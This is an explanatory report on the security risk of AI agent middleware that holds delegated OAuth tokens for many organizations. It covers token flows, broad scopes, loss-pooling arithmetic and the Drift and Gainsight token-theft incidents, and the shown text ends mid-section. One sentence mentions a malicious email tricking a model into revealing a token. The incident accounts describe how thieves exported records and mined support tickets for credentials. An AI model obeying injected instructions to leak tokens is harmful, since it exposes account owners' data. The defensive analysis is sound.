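# Concentration risk when agent middleware holds credentials for thousands of organizations

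## How agent middleware comes to hold other organizations' credentials

Agent middleware is an online service that sits between AI agents and the applications they use, and holds the credentials for those applications. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task and then carries it out by calling other software, such as to read a mailbox, open a ticket, or update a sales record. To do this in someone's account, it needs a delegated credential, a token or key that lets a third party act on the account owner's behalf. Middleware companies collect these credentials from the staff of many organizations and keep them in a database or cache called a token store. An intruder who breaks into one such company may therefore reach accounts at many organizations, sometimes thousands, however good those organizations' own security is. This is an example of concentration risk, the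 risk that arises when many organizations depend on one supplier.

Most delegated access runs on OAuth, an internet standard that replaced password sharing. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the older practice, in which an outside application that wanted a person's data had to store that person's password, typically in clear text. This gave the application full access to the account. The person could revoke its access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other application, and a break-in at any one of them exposed everything the password protected. Under OAuth, the application instead receives a token with a limited lifetime and a scope, which is the list of actions and data the token permits. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches someone's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning the password.

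OAuth thus limits what one application can do in one account. It does not limit how many people's tokens one application may collect.

### One mailbox, step by step

Suppose an employee of Acme, an imaginary company, uses a sales assistant from a small software vendor. The vendor connects the assistant to Gmail through Composio rather than writing its own connection. Composio connects agents to outside applications and has itself suffered a breach. The assistant therefore reaches Acme's mailbox through two companies, and the employee may have heard of only one.

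Some of the setup happens before the employee arrives. Google requires the developer of a server application to register it and obtain a client ID and a client secret. The secret is an app credential, which proves the application's identity to Google. By default, Composio has already registered, so the vendor has nothing to set up.

An employee asks an assistant to summarize the day's email. According to Composio's *Authentication*, the software finds no Gmail connection and posts a link in the chat. The employee follows the link and signs in on Google's site, so neither the assistant's vendor nor Composio sees the password. Google then shows a consent screen listing the permissions the application is requesting. That screen gives the application's name as "Composio" unless the vendor has registered its own app, according to Composio's *General FAQs*.

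If the employee agrees, Google sends the browser back with an authorization code, which does not by itself give access to Gmail. Composio's server sends the code to Google along with the client ID and secret, and Google returns an access token and a refresh token. This exchange lets Google check which application is asking and keeps the tokens out of the employee's browser. Gmail accepts the access token as proof of permission, but that token soon expires. The refresh token lasts longer, and Composio uses it only to get new access tokens from Google without asking the employee again.

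Composio stores both tokens under an ID that the vendor has chosen for this employee. According to *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026), a post on the company's blog, Composio encrypts the tokens with a key for each project, encrypts that key with a master key, and keeps the master key in Amazon's key-management service. A project is Composio's version of a tenant, one customer organization's separate space within a shared service. The separation is logical rather than physical, meaning that customers share the same software and a filter on every database query keeps their records apart.

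Three weeks later the employee is on holiday and the assistant runs its nightly summary. The vendor's server sends Composio a request with the employee's ID, the name of the tool and its arguments. Composio checks which project and user the request belongs to, renews the access token if it is about to expire, and starts a temporary container, an isolated space for running one program. There it decrypts the token, attaches it to a request to Gmail and returns the messages. Neither the vendor nor the language model handles the token, and the employee does not have to do anything.

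This can go on until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it by cancelling it at the application that issued it. O'Leary explains that deleting the connection at Composio stops further calls through the platform, but that Composio asks the application to cancel the token only if the customer has switched that option on. Composio's *Connected Accounts* describes this upstream cancellation as "best effort". A copy that a thief took earlier could still work at Google after the customer had deleted the connection.

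### What a thief gains from each secret

The story has three kinds of secret in it, and they are worth very different amounts to a thief.

End users' tokens are the most direct target for a thief. An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), a companion to the main standard, defines as one that any party in possession of it can use. (A sender-constrained token works only with a cryptographic key that its rightful user holds.) Whoever copies the employee's access token can read the mailbox from any computer until the token expires. Arcade (2026), a competitor of Composio, points out that the application cannot tell such a thief from the platform, because the application issued the token to the platform. A refresh token gives longer access, but in Hardt's scheme a server application must also prove its own identity to redeem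 one, so a thief who has only that application's refresh tokens cannot use them.

Some connections lack even that protection. Composio's platform also supports Basic Auth, which uses a username and password, and API keys, which are fixed strings that identify a caller to a service and often never expire. Part of the practice that OAuth was meant to end therefore continues inside the token store. API keys are common among agents generally. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organizations that run their agents on shared keys.

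The app credential cannot open a mailbox by itself, but a thief who has both the client secret and the refresh tokens can obtain new access tokens for as long as the refresh tokens last. By default, all customers who rely on Composio's Gmail registration share one app credential, so losing that secret affects all of them. A vendor can register its own app instead, but Composio still has to keep the vendor's client secret to renew tokens.

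The vendor uses a platform API key to call Composio. O'Leary writes that Composio stores only hashes of these keys, which can't be reversed to recover the originals, so an intruder in Composio's database would not find the keys there. They are more likely to leak from the vendor's source code or a developer's laptop. A thief with an unrestricted key does not need a token, because the caller supplies the user ID. The thief can ask the platform to act as any user in that project, and the platform will attach the right credential. The key doesn't work for other projects, but if a vendor puts all its clients in one project, a stolen key exposes all of them. O'Leary recommends a separate project for each client.

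Previously, a project setting determined whether Composio masked access and refresh tokens in its responses. Where masking was off, a thief with a stolen platform API key could have downloaded the tokens and kept using them after the customer cancelled the key. Composio's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the company began removing these tokens from its responses for all connections that use its own app registrations, whatever the project's settings.

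Encryption helps against someone who copies the token store. It does much less in a runtime compromise, in which the attacker runs code inside the live platform, because the platform has to decrypt each token to use it. Logs can also be worth stealing. O'Leary notes that Composio by default keeps the full content of requests and responses in its logs for up to a year, so the logs may hold the text of the employee's email. Customers can turn this off, but doing so does not erase existing logs.

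### Why the tokens end up in one place

An agent that writes a nightly summary needs a credential while its user is away, so a server must hold it. This practice predates AI agents. Google's developer documentation for server applications, *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications*, describes an "offline access" setting for the same purpose. With agents, products need this access more often and for longer. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that oversees the main protocol for connecting agents, observes that conventional OAuth deployments tend to assume short interactions, while an agent's task may run for a long time, span several systems and need more permissions along the way.

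The same few companies store tokens for everybody mostly because connecting to each application takes so much labor. Each application has its own registration and token lifetimes, and tends to change both. Choubey (2026) reports in *Packaged proof*, another post from Composio, that the sales-agent company 11x saved about 380 engineering hours across four connections. Composio sells the alternative to doing this work in-house, so it has an interest in the figure, but a saving is plausible, and it would be much larger for a product with a hundred connections.

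Application owners also impose costs on developers. Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires a public application that reads consumers' mailboxes through a server to pass a security assessment by an independent, Google-approved assessor at least every 12 months. Google exempts applications used only by an organization's own staff, so the requirement falls on vendors that sell to others. A platform can pass one assessment and spread the cost over all its customers. Google presents the rule as a protection for users, which it surely is, but it probably also steers small developers toward shared platforms.

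The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also leads middleware to hold credentials. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 as a common format for connecting AI applications with outside systems. The AI application runs an MCP client, which connects to an MCP server that sits in front of the outside system and offers tools the model can call. In the specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), a protected server is an OAuth resource server, so the client must present an access token to use it. That token covers only the connection between client and server. The engineer peteski22 (2025) pointed out in *mcps identity crisis when security theatre meets enterprise reality* that the protocol's security guidance forbade a server to pass the client's token to the application behind it, while the specification of the time gave no standard method for the server to authenticate to that application. Server operators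 therefore gave their servers separate credentials. Grafana's official server, for instance, took a service-account token from its configuration. The ban is sensible because a token meant for one service should not work at another, but as a result each server holds credentials.

There are also security arguments for central storage. If the model never sees a token, a malicious email that tricks the model cannot make it reveal one. Choubey argues that when someone leaves a company, an administrator can find that person's connections in one list instead of searching developers' machines. A vendor with three engineers might well protect tokens less effectively than a specialist would.

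### Why the scopes run broad

Google offers several levels of access to a Gmail account, called scopes. One lets an application only send email, another lets it read, write and send, and the widest lets it "read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that works and to ask for more only when the user needs it.

That advice suits general-purpose agents poorly, because their developers do not know in advance what users will ask for. Arcade gives this as the main reason agent platforms request wide permissions. A product that might send mail, edit documents and manage a calendar requests the scopes for all three. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) explains more formally that OAuth fixes a scope when the user consents, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed beforehand.

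Middleware companies request some of this broad access simply for convenience. Procesio, which sells workflow software, justifies requesting full Google Drive access in *Google OAuth Scopes* by citing features that users might want, though users can narrow the request. In a forum post titled *How to Restrict OAuth Scopes for Gmail in n8n to Only gmail.send*, a user of the workflow tool n8n needed only to send mail and manage a calendar, but found that Google also flagged requests for read, edit and full mailbox access. This is one user's report, but connectors shared by many customers tend to request whatever access any of them might need.

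Platforms let customers restrict agents more narrowly than the token's scope does. A Composio customer can bar an agent from deleting mail, for example, and the platform will refuse any delete call the model makes. But the platform enforces this restriction, so if someone steals the token, Gmail will enforce only the scope. Arcade requests scopes tool by tool, which narrows the token's scope but means asking the user for consent more often.

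### Which services count

Agent middleware comes in several forms, and some products belong to more than one.

| Kind | What it does | What it holds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration platform | Gives developers ready-made connections to many applications | End users' tokens, app credentials | Composio, Arcade, Pipedream |
| Tool gateway | Routes agents' tool calls through one checkpoint for policy and logging | Credentials for the tools behind it | Composio's MCP Gateway |
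| Model gateway | Forwards prompts to several AI companies' models | API keys for those models | OpenRouter, LiteLLM |
| Workflow tool | Runs sequences of steps across applications, now often with an agent among them | Tokens and keys for each step | n8n, Procesio |
| AI assistant with built-in connectors | Works in the user's accounts directly from a chat or office product | Its own users' tokens | Claude, Context.ai's retired AI Office Suite |

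Model gateways are unusual because the application they connect to is itself a model. An attacker who breaches one can run up other people's bills and perhaps get their stored prompts, but doesn't get access to their mailboxes. A company that runs n8n or LiteLLM on its own servers still has a token store, but it holds only that company's credentials.

An identity provider confirms who a person is at login, which is a different job from middleware's, but the two roles are starting to overlap. Auth0 is a login company, but its *Connected Accounts for Token Vault* describes a product that also stores users' access and refresh tokens for services such as Google, GitHub and Slack, and in that role Auth0 is middleware. Password managers also store secrets for many organizations, but most encrypt each customer's vault with a key derived from the customer's master password, so the company cannot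 read the contents. Middleware that works unattended normally cannot do this, because its servers need a usable token when the user is away.

An agent can also work without borrowing an employee's access. Nylas, which sells email connections to developers, describes giving the agent its own mailbox. This limits what a stolen credential exposes, but the agent then cannot summarize the email in an employee's mailbox.

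### How many connections

The main evidence of scale is the companies' own claims. Choubey claims that Composio manages more than a million connected accounts across more than 1,000 applications and handles over 300 million tool calls a month. The account figure counts connections rather than organizations, so one person with a work and a private Gmail account counts twice. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), both lead maintainers of MCP, report in *The 2026-07-28 Specification* that the protocol's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That figure includes repeated automated downloads, so it shows fast adoption but not how many companies have connected an agent to anything.

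A small platform can put many organizations at risk. Attackers stole tokens from Context.ai's AI Office Suite in March 2026, when the product was already being phased out. They used one of the tokens to enter the systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company. According to Vercel, the suite had hundreds of users across many organizations.

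## Concentration, aggregation and correlated failure

The Context.ai theft showed that a supplier's market share is a poor guide to the harm a breach can do. People discussing this risk often use "concentration" to mean several things, four of which need separate names.

Concentration, in the strict sense, means that many organizations depend on one supplier. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, treat a market above 2,500 as very concentrated.

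Aggregation means that one store holds many secrets. It can be severe even in a market with little concentration. Twenty middleware companies with 5% of the market each would score only 500 on the index, but each might still hold tokens for thousands of organizations.

Monoculture means that many operators run the same software, each on its own machines and with its own credentials. *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Forscey, Bateman and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case, Log4j, an obscure utility embedded in millions, perhaps billions, of devices and business systems. When researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it in 2021, no single company could fix it for everyone, and many organizations struggled to find their copies under layers of other software.

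In a correlated failure, many organizations suffer losses together from a shared cause. Concentration, aggregation and monoculture are arrangements that can produce this outcome. The cause can be an accident as well as an attack. Forscey and colleagues recount that in October 2021 a mistaken command during routine maintenance took Facebook's services offline for six hours, and the small businesses that relied on them all lost service at the same moment.

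### Three test cases

Suppose a thousand firms each run the same tool gateway on their own servers, and the gateway has a flaw that lets intruders in. This is a monoculture without aggregation, since each server holds only one firm's credentials. A thief has to find and attack the servers one at a time, and some will be unreachable from the internet or patched in time. Automation can still let the thief breach many firms. Forscey and colleagues cite a criminal group that used a previously unknown flaw in Kaseya's IT management tool to infect between 800 and 1,500 businesses in 2021.

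Now suppose one supplier hosts all thousand firms but isolates them. Each has its own machines and keys, and no administrator account, update channel or app credential reaches more than one. Concentration is still high, because all thousand would lose the service if the supplier went bankrupt. But a thief who got into one firm's space would hold only that firm's tokens. This is a strict condition, and Composio's tenants do not meet it because they share software. Nor would a supplier that gave every customer a separate database but let its support staff log in to all of them with one account. Even perfectly separate tenants would probably run identical code, so a flaw in one copy would exist in every copy.

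In the last case, the supplier has no token store. Some applications let a supplier obtain tokens with its app credential alone, once a customer has approved the supplier's app. With GitHub's apps, for example, the developer can use its private key to obtain a short-lived token for any account that has installed the app, then discard the token after use. A thief with the private key could obtain tokens for every customer. In the Gmail example, a thief would also have needed the employee's refresh token. Counting stored tokens would miss this risk, and encrypting a token store would not reduce it.

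| Arrangement | Concentration | Aggregation | Monoculture | What one theft can expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared platform with one token store | Yes | Yes | No | Every customer |
| A thousand firms with the same flawed gateway | Only for fixes and updates | No | Yes | One firm, but the thief can repeat the attack |
| One supplier with truly isolated tenants | Yes | No | No, though tenants may share flaws | One firm |
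| One app credential for all tenants, no token store | Yes | No | No | Every customer |

### When a loss is systemic

A correlated loss becomes systemic when it spreads beyond the supplier's direct customers and impairs services that other people rely on. If a thief copies email from a thousand firms, the loss is correlated and may be very large, but it is not yet systemic. It would become systemic if the thief used a stolen token to enter a company that hosts websites and those sites went down. Such a chain might begin with a route like the one from Context.ai into Vercel.

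Forscey and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of systemic cyber risk. In *Systemic Cyber Risk Reduction Venture* (2023), the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a definition close to the one above, in which the failure of one component has consequences across a whole system. The insurer AIG counted any event that could affect many companies at the same time, which is correlated failure. Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance*, distinguish "systematic" risks, which come from a shared weakness such as common software, from "systemic" ones, which spread by contagion or through an attack on a supplier. They classify risks by how the damage spreads because that determines which mathematics an insurer needs. Under their scheme, any theft from a shared token store would probably count as systemic, even if it caused little harm.

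Two ransomware attacks illustrate the difference between correlated failure and systemic loss. In June 2024 criminals attacked CDK Global, which runs software for car dealers, and the outage hit thousands of dealerships, according to Fortune's *JPMorgan CISO says three trends play a role in how he protects* (2024). McConnon, in *The software supply chain was always vulnerable*, cites an estimate that dealers lost more than $1 billion. AIG would have called that systemic. On the stricter definition it was mainly a correlated failure among CDK's customers, and systemic only to the extent that it also harmed others, such as car buyers. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused a brief systemic loss without correlated failure. It had one direct victim, but the company shut down fuel pipelines serving the US East Coast, which disrupted road transport.

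### The arithmetic of pooling

Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 2% chance of a breach in any year, and each breach causes a loss of $100,000. On average, 20 organizations have a breach each year, so the expected loss is $2 million a year, whether the breaches happen separately or all at once.

The spread around the average differs greatly. If breaches are independent, the annual number has a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4 breaches, equivalent to $0.44 million. Most years would cost between about $1.1 million and $2.9 million, and a year with 40 or more breaches would occur about once in 23,000 years. If all 1,000 organizations use one platform and a breach there exposes them all, on average 98 years in 100 would cost nothing and the other two would cost $100 million each. The standard deviation is then $100 million × √(0.02 × 0.98), or $14 million.

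A monoculture falls in between. Awiszus and colleagues model shared weaknesses as a common factor that raises every firm's risk at once, though which firms suffer is still random. Suppose attackers find a serious flaw in a widely used gateway in 4% of years, and half of the 1,000 firms are then breached. Each firm's yearly chance is again 2%, but the standard deviation is $9.8 million.

| Arrangement | Each firm's yearly chance of breach | Expected yearly loss | Standard deviation | Loss in a very bad year |
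|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent breaches | 2% | $2 million | $0.44 million | About $4 million |
| Same flawed gateway | 2% | $2 million | $9.8 million | About $50 million |
| One shared platform | 2% | $2 million | $14 million | $100 million |
| One shared platform, better defended | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $7.1 million | $100 million |

The last row reflects the argument middleware companies would make for themselves. If a specialist's better defenses cut the chance of breach to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall by three quarters, but there would still be a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing $100 million.

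An individual customer has little reason to care about that. Its own expected loss falls from $2,000 a year to $500, and it loses $100,000 in a breach whether or not 999 others do too. The difference matters to whoever bears the combined losses, such as an insurer or a government. An insurer could cover almost any year of independent breaches with $4 million. To cover a breach of the shared platform, it would need access to $100 million, even though such breaches cost an average of only $0.5 million a year.

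Even a small correlation between firms' breaches can make the total loss much more variable. If every pair of firms has a breach correlation of ρ, the variance of the total loss is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if breaches were independent, where n is the number of firms. With 1,000 firms, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the total loss from $0.44 million to about $1.5 million.

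If losses simply add up and the 0.5% figure is right, average losses are a quarter as large with the shared platform, and it would be odd for anyone but an insurer to reject it because of the rare large loss. That conclusion could fail in two main ways. A simultaneous breach might cost each victim more, perhaps because a thousand firms need the same few incident responders in the same week. The platform's advantage would disappear if the loss per firm rose from $100,000 to $400,000. The 0.5% figure might also stop holding once attackers notice how much they could gain by breaching the platform.

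### How pooling changes the attacker's choice

Suppose a thief could make $5,000 from one firm's accounts but would have to spend $10,000 to break in, so the firm isn't worth attacking. If a platform stores the tokens of 1,000 such firms, a thief who breaks into it could make $5 million. An attack costing $1 million would then be profitable on average if it had better than a one-in-five chance of success.

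Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020) model this contest for financial platforms in *Efficient Cyber Risk*. A hacker who spends *a* against a platform with security level *D* succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−a/D), so each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The hacker maximizes the expected prize minus the spending. If the prize *V* is smaller than *D*, the hacker spends nothing. If it is larger, the hacker keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar of expected gain. At that point e^(−a/D) equals D/V, so the chance of a breach is 1 − D/V.

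On these assumptions, security has to grow in proportion to the prize to keep the chance of a breach constant. A small firm with a security level of $10,000 would not be attacked for a prize of $5,000. A platform a hundred times as strong, with a security level of $1 million and a prize of $5 million, has an 80% chance of a breach. Reducing that chance to 0.5% would take a security level of nearly $5 million. These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes a hacker who knows the platform's defenses, cares only about money and never gets arrested. A spy agency might attack a platform to reach one customer, which would expose all the others whatever their tokens were worth.

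Brolley and colleagues find that, in large markets, a single platform invests more in security and suffers fewer successful attacks than competing platforms do. Clients are still better off with competition, because they pay lower fees and lose only part of their assets in any one breach. That result depends partly on the model's assumptions that the harm to a client grows with the square of its loss and that a client can divide its business between two platforms. A company could send its email through one middleware supplier and its sales records through another, but it can't divide a single mailbox between them.

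Some evidence suggests that attackers favor widely used systems. Geer, Jardine and Leverett point to the long history of malware for Windows and the relatively small amount for Macs. In one formal model they cite, which assumes that the two systems are equally vulnerable, rational malware writers would ignore the Mac until it had about a sixth of the market. They also observe that popular targets face more attempts, which makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Small organizations may benefit because attackers who concentrate on hubs have less time for them, but those whose tokens are stored in a hub are still exposed.

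### Older versions of the argument

Security researchers and economists worked out much of this before AI agents existed. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned about the dominance of Microsoft. Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all machines therefore had the same flaws, and a worm such as Slammer could spread between them with little guesswork. The report separates redundancy from diversity. Redundancy protects against random faults, but extra computers with the same flaw don't help against an attack that can reach them all, so an organization also needs computers of different kinds. The report proposed that no operating system should have more than half of the installed base in a critical industry or in government.

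Geer (2003) records in *Monopoly Considered Harmful* that the trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft during its antitrust case, and that the report set off a heated debate over whether software monocultures existed at all. The report's distinction between redundancy and diversity also applies to token stores. A backup copy of a token store keeps the service running if the original fails, but it also gives thieves a second place to steal the same tokens. The proposed 50% cap would do little to limit aggregation in middleware, which can be severe even when no company has more than 5% of the market.

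In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) ask whether firms protect themselves enough when their safety also depends on others. In their main example, an airline can screen the bags it checks in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag transferred from an airline that does not screen. They work through a case with two airlines. Without screening, each has a 20% chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in a bag it checked in itself, and a 10% chance of receiving a bomb in a bag transferred from the other. Screening costs 185.

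Screening costs each airline 185. It saves an expected 200 if the other airline also screens, but only 180 if the other does not, because a transferred bomb would sometimes have caused the same loss anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. It is stable for both to screen or for neither to, although each airline's expected cost is 185 when both screen and 280 when neither does.

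In computer networks where one infected machine can infect all the others, Kunreuther and Heal find that the incentive to protect one's own machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. Their model holds the probability of attack fixed, though they acknowledge that it may change with the security measures people adopt. Customers of a middleware platform are in a similar position if tenant isolation is weak, because an intruder might get in through one careless customer and reach the rest. The model fits a well-isolated platform less closely, because there the danger comes from the platform itself and its customers can do little about it. The platform's own incentive to prevent a breach may also be weak. In the model by Brolley and colleagues, a platform that suffers a breach forfeits only its fee, while the client loses the assets.

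Insurers also face the problem of correlated failure. In *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, Böhme and Kataria (2006) separate correlation inside a firm from correlation across firms. A rogue employee may damage many systems at only one firm, while a worm can damage many systems at many firms. They made rough estimates of both kinds of correlation using records from decoy computers set up to attract attackers. Correlation across firms affects the premium an insurer charges, and correlation inside a firm affects whether the firm wants insurance. They develop this point in *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006).

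A stolen token store is likely to expose many firms at once. If a firm's agents reach its email, code and sales records through one platform, the theft is also likely to expose several of that firm's systems together. Firms would then want insurance most in the cases that insurers find most expensive to cover.

### The JPMorganChase letter

The argument reached a wider audience in late April 2025, around the time of the RSA Conference, a large security-industry meeting. Opet (2025), chief information security officer of JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, published *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. The letter argued that software as a service, which suppliers run and customers use over the internet, makes organizations depend on a few providers and so creates single points of failure. When companies ran software in many separate environments, differences in their security practices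 limited how far one breach could spread. Opet had made a similar point to Fortune in November 2024, using CDK Global as the example.

The more original part of the letter is about delegated credentials. Opet describes an AI service that optimizes calendars and connects to a company's email with a read-only role and an authentication token. If attackers compromise the service, they get confidential data and internal messages. This would be true even if the calendar service had fifty competitors, so the problem is aggregation as much as concentration. Opet also warns about "opaque fourth-party vendor dependencies", meaning the suppliers of a company's suppliers. Composio is an example, because the Acme employee's sales assistant quietly connects through it.

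Opet asks suppliers for secure default settings and continuous evidence that their controls work. The letter's partial remedies include confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data during processing, and letting customers host the software themselves. Opet ends by calling for these integration models to be rejected until better solutions exist. As evidence, the letter mentions several incidents at the bank's suppliers over three years, some of which led the bank to isolate a supplier, but it doesn't identify the incidents or give figures.

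In CSO Online's *Chase CISO condemns the security of the industry’s SaaS offerings*, analysts broadly agreed with the diagnosis but could not tell what Opet wanted companies to do. Georgia Cooke of ABI Research also disputed the link to market concentration, arguing that online delivery lets small suppliers start with less money, and that dependence on a few suppliers creates a single point of failure however they deliver their software. This is a fair objection to the first half of the letter, but it doesn't address the calendar example. Lower startup costs may even make aggregation harder to see, because they increase the number of small companies that hold other people's tokens.

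Fritz Jean-Louis of Info-Tech Research Group thought Opet went too far in suggesting that older defenses, such as network segmentation, may no longer be viable. These defenses can still slow an intruder who has abused a stolen token. Jean-Louis wanted more specific demands, including short-lived tokens bound to their rightful user and permissions granted only when needed.

Suppliers mostly welcomed the letter, and several recommended what they already sold. The head of governance, risk and compliance at AutoRek, a financial software company, wrote in TechRadar's *From Risk to Resilience* that suppliers should offer separate installations for each customer, as AutoRek does. Amir Khayat, who runs the security company Vorlon, reported in SC Media's *Why JP Morgan Chase’s Patrick Opet’s letter at RSAC hit a nerve* that 40% of the 70 popular online services Vorlon examined had logs that did not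 distinguish people from automated connections. Vorlon has a commercial interest in that finding, but if it is roughly right, many customers would struggle to notice a thief using a stolen token.

According to Defensible Systems' *Some Thoughts Pat Opet's open letter*, the industry also expects too much of OAuth. The protocol communicates access decisions between systems, but somebody still has to make those decisions well, and MCP leaves much of this work to developers.

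Mark Townsend of the security company AcceleTrex said in Infosecurity Magazine's *JPMorgan CISO Urges SaaS Security Reset* that little would change until more customers made the same demands. Kunreuther and Heal's airlines face a similar problem. A single buyer that refuses risky integrations loses their convenience and changes little for anyone else, but if enough large buyers refuse, suppliers have to offer something safer, which smaller customers can use too. JPMorganChase may be big enough to start such a shift, but an official at the bank told CSO Online that the letter did not threaten a boycott and only commented on integration models that handle risk poorly and on the bank's decisions not to support them.

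## Stolen token stores: Drift, Gainsight and Klue

Between August 2025 and June 2026, thieves used tokens belonging to three business-software suppliers, Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue, to get into the Salesforce accounts of those suppliers' customers. Salesforce hosts the databases in which companies keep their contacts, sales and support requests, and each company has its own tenant, which Salesforce calls an instance. In October 2026, intruders used a fourth supplier, ConnectWise, to reach tenants of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email and office service, with one app credential rather than a collection of tokens.

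All four suppliers had delegated access to many organizations at once, as agent middleware does, but none is agent middleware in the strict sense. They connected their own products to customers' accounts, while a platform such as Composio connects other developers' agents. Drift, the Salesloft product whose tokens the thieves took, comes closest because it is an AI chat agent.

An organization is a confirmed victim if it or an investigator found that intruders got into its account, and a potential victim if the thieves had a credential that might have worked there. Victim counts from the attackers are weaker evidence, since a bigger number puts more pressure on a supplier to pay. Published counts for Gainsight range from "a handful" to 285.

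### Drift, August 2025

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce. Salesloft bought Drift in 2024. According to The Record's *Salesloft*, the incident-response firm Mandiant found that an intruder got in through a Salesloft account on GitHub, where the company's developers stored their code, and had access to it from March to June 2025. In that time the intruder downloaded material from several code repositories, added a guest user, set up automated workflows and explored the systems that ran Salesloft and Drift. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing service, and stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

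*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat-intelligence group, reports that thieves used Drift's tokens to export large volumes of records from many companies' Salesforce instances from August 8 to at least August 18. The thieves then deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues found no weakness in Salesforce's core platform, which accepted the tokens because they were genuine.

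By August 20 Salesloft and Salesforce knew of the theft, and together they revoked every active Drift access and refresh token. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft first said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On August 28 Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and advised all Drift customers to treat every credential stored in or connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

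The eight-day gap shows one difficulty in cleaning up after the theft of a token store. Salesforce's action on August 20 did not affect the Google tokens, which apparently kept working until someone discovered that the thieves had them too. After a theft from a middleware platform that connects to a thousand applications, many companies would need to act.

Austin Larsen, the advisory's lead author, told The Record that Google knew of at least 700 victims of the token theft, and that the number of potential victims was larger because Drift connected to platforms besides Salesforce. It is safest to read the 700 as a count of organizations whose tokens the thieves held, since the figure does not show how many lost data. teiss' *Salesforce revokes Gainsight app tokens after detecting unauthorized access attempts* puts the theft at 1.5 billion records from roughly 760 companies. The number of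 companies is close to Larsen's, but Google's advisory gives no record count to support the 1.5 billion figure.

The security companies Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, Tenable and Proofpoint were among the victims that publicly identified themselves. Most of the stolen material was support tickets and business contact details, The Record reports, but some losses were worse. Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, said intruders had seen customers' government IDs, account numbers and Social Insurance numbers, though they took no money.

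### Why the thieves searched the stolen data for credentials

Larsen and colleagues judge that the thieves mainly wanted more credentials. After exporting the records, the thieves searched them for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a service companies use to store and analyze data. Customer databases can contain these credentials because support tickets are free text, and people with a technical problem often paste in logs, keys or passwords when asking for help.

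A cloud key is more useful to thieves than a list of contacts because it may open the systems where a company keeps the rest of its data. The thieves lost their access to Salesforce on August 20, but a key copied from a ticket kept working until its owner cancelled it. That owner might be a customer of Drift's customer and might never have heard of Drift.

Cloudflare (2025), which protects and speeds up other companies' websites, published a detailed account of its losses. The earliest sign was on August 9, when someone tested an API token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The token was invalid, and Cloudflare could not establish where it came from, but suggested that the thieves might have found it in the records of another Drift customer. If so, they were already trying secrets stolen from one victim on other companies a day after the thefts began.

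The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce instance late on August 12 with a credential stolen from Drift. Over the next two days the thief studied how the data was organized, counted the accounts and users, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. After almost 48 hours of inactivity, the thief returned on August 16 to count the support cases. On August 17 the thief exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

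The thief took the subject and body of each case, along with customers' contact details, but did not get attachments or access to Cloudflare's own services. Cloudflare wrote tools to scan the stolen text for secrets and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity involving them.

Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the theft on August 23, six days after the export and three days after the tokens stopped working. Cloudflare disabled Drift's account, removed all Salesloft software and disconnected every outside integration from its Salesforce instance. Before reconnecting them, it issued new secrets, which it now changes every week. It notified the affected customers on September 2.

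Cloudflare could cancel its own tokens, but not a password for another company's service that a customer had pasted into a ticket. It therefore told customers to treat anything they had shared through support as compromised. Most of the other victims probably had fewer people to do this work. Cloudflare's timeline also suggests that revocation must be very quick to help. The thief spent more than four days inside before the export, which left time to catch the intrusion, but the export itself took minutes.

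### Gainsight, November 2025

Gainsight sells software that companies use to look after their existing customers, and it too connects to Salesforce. According to Palo Alto Networks, Gainsight acknowledged on September 3, 2025 that it was also a victim of the Drift theft. Eleven weeks later, Salesforce noticed someone using Gainsight's tokens from computers that did not belong to Gainsight.

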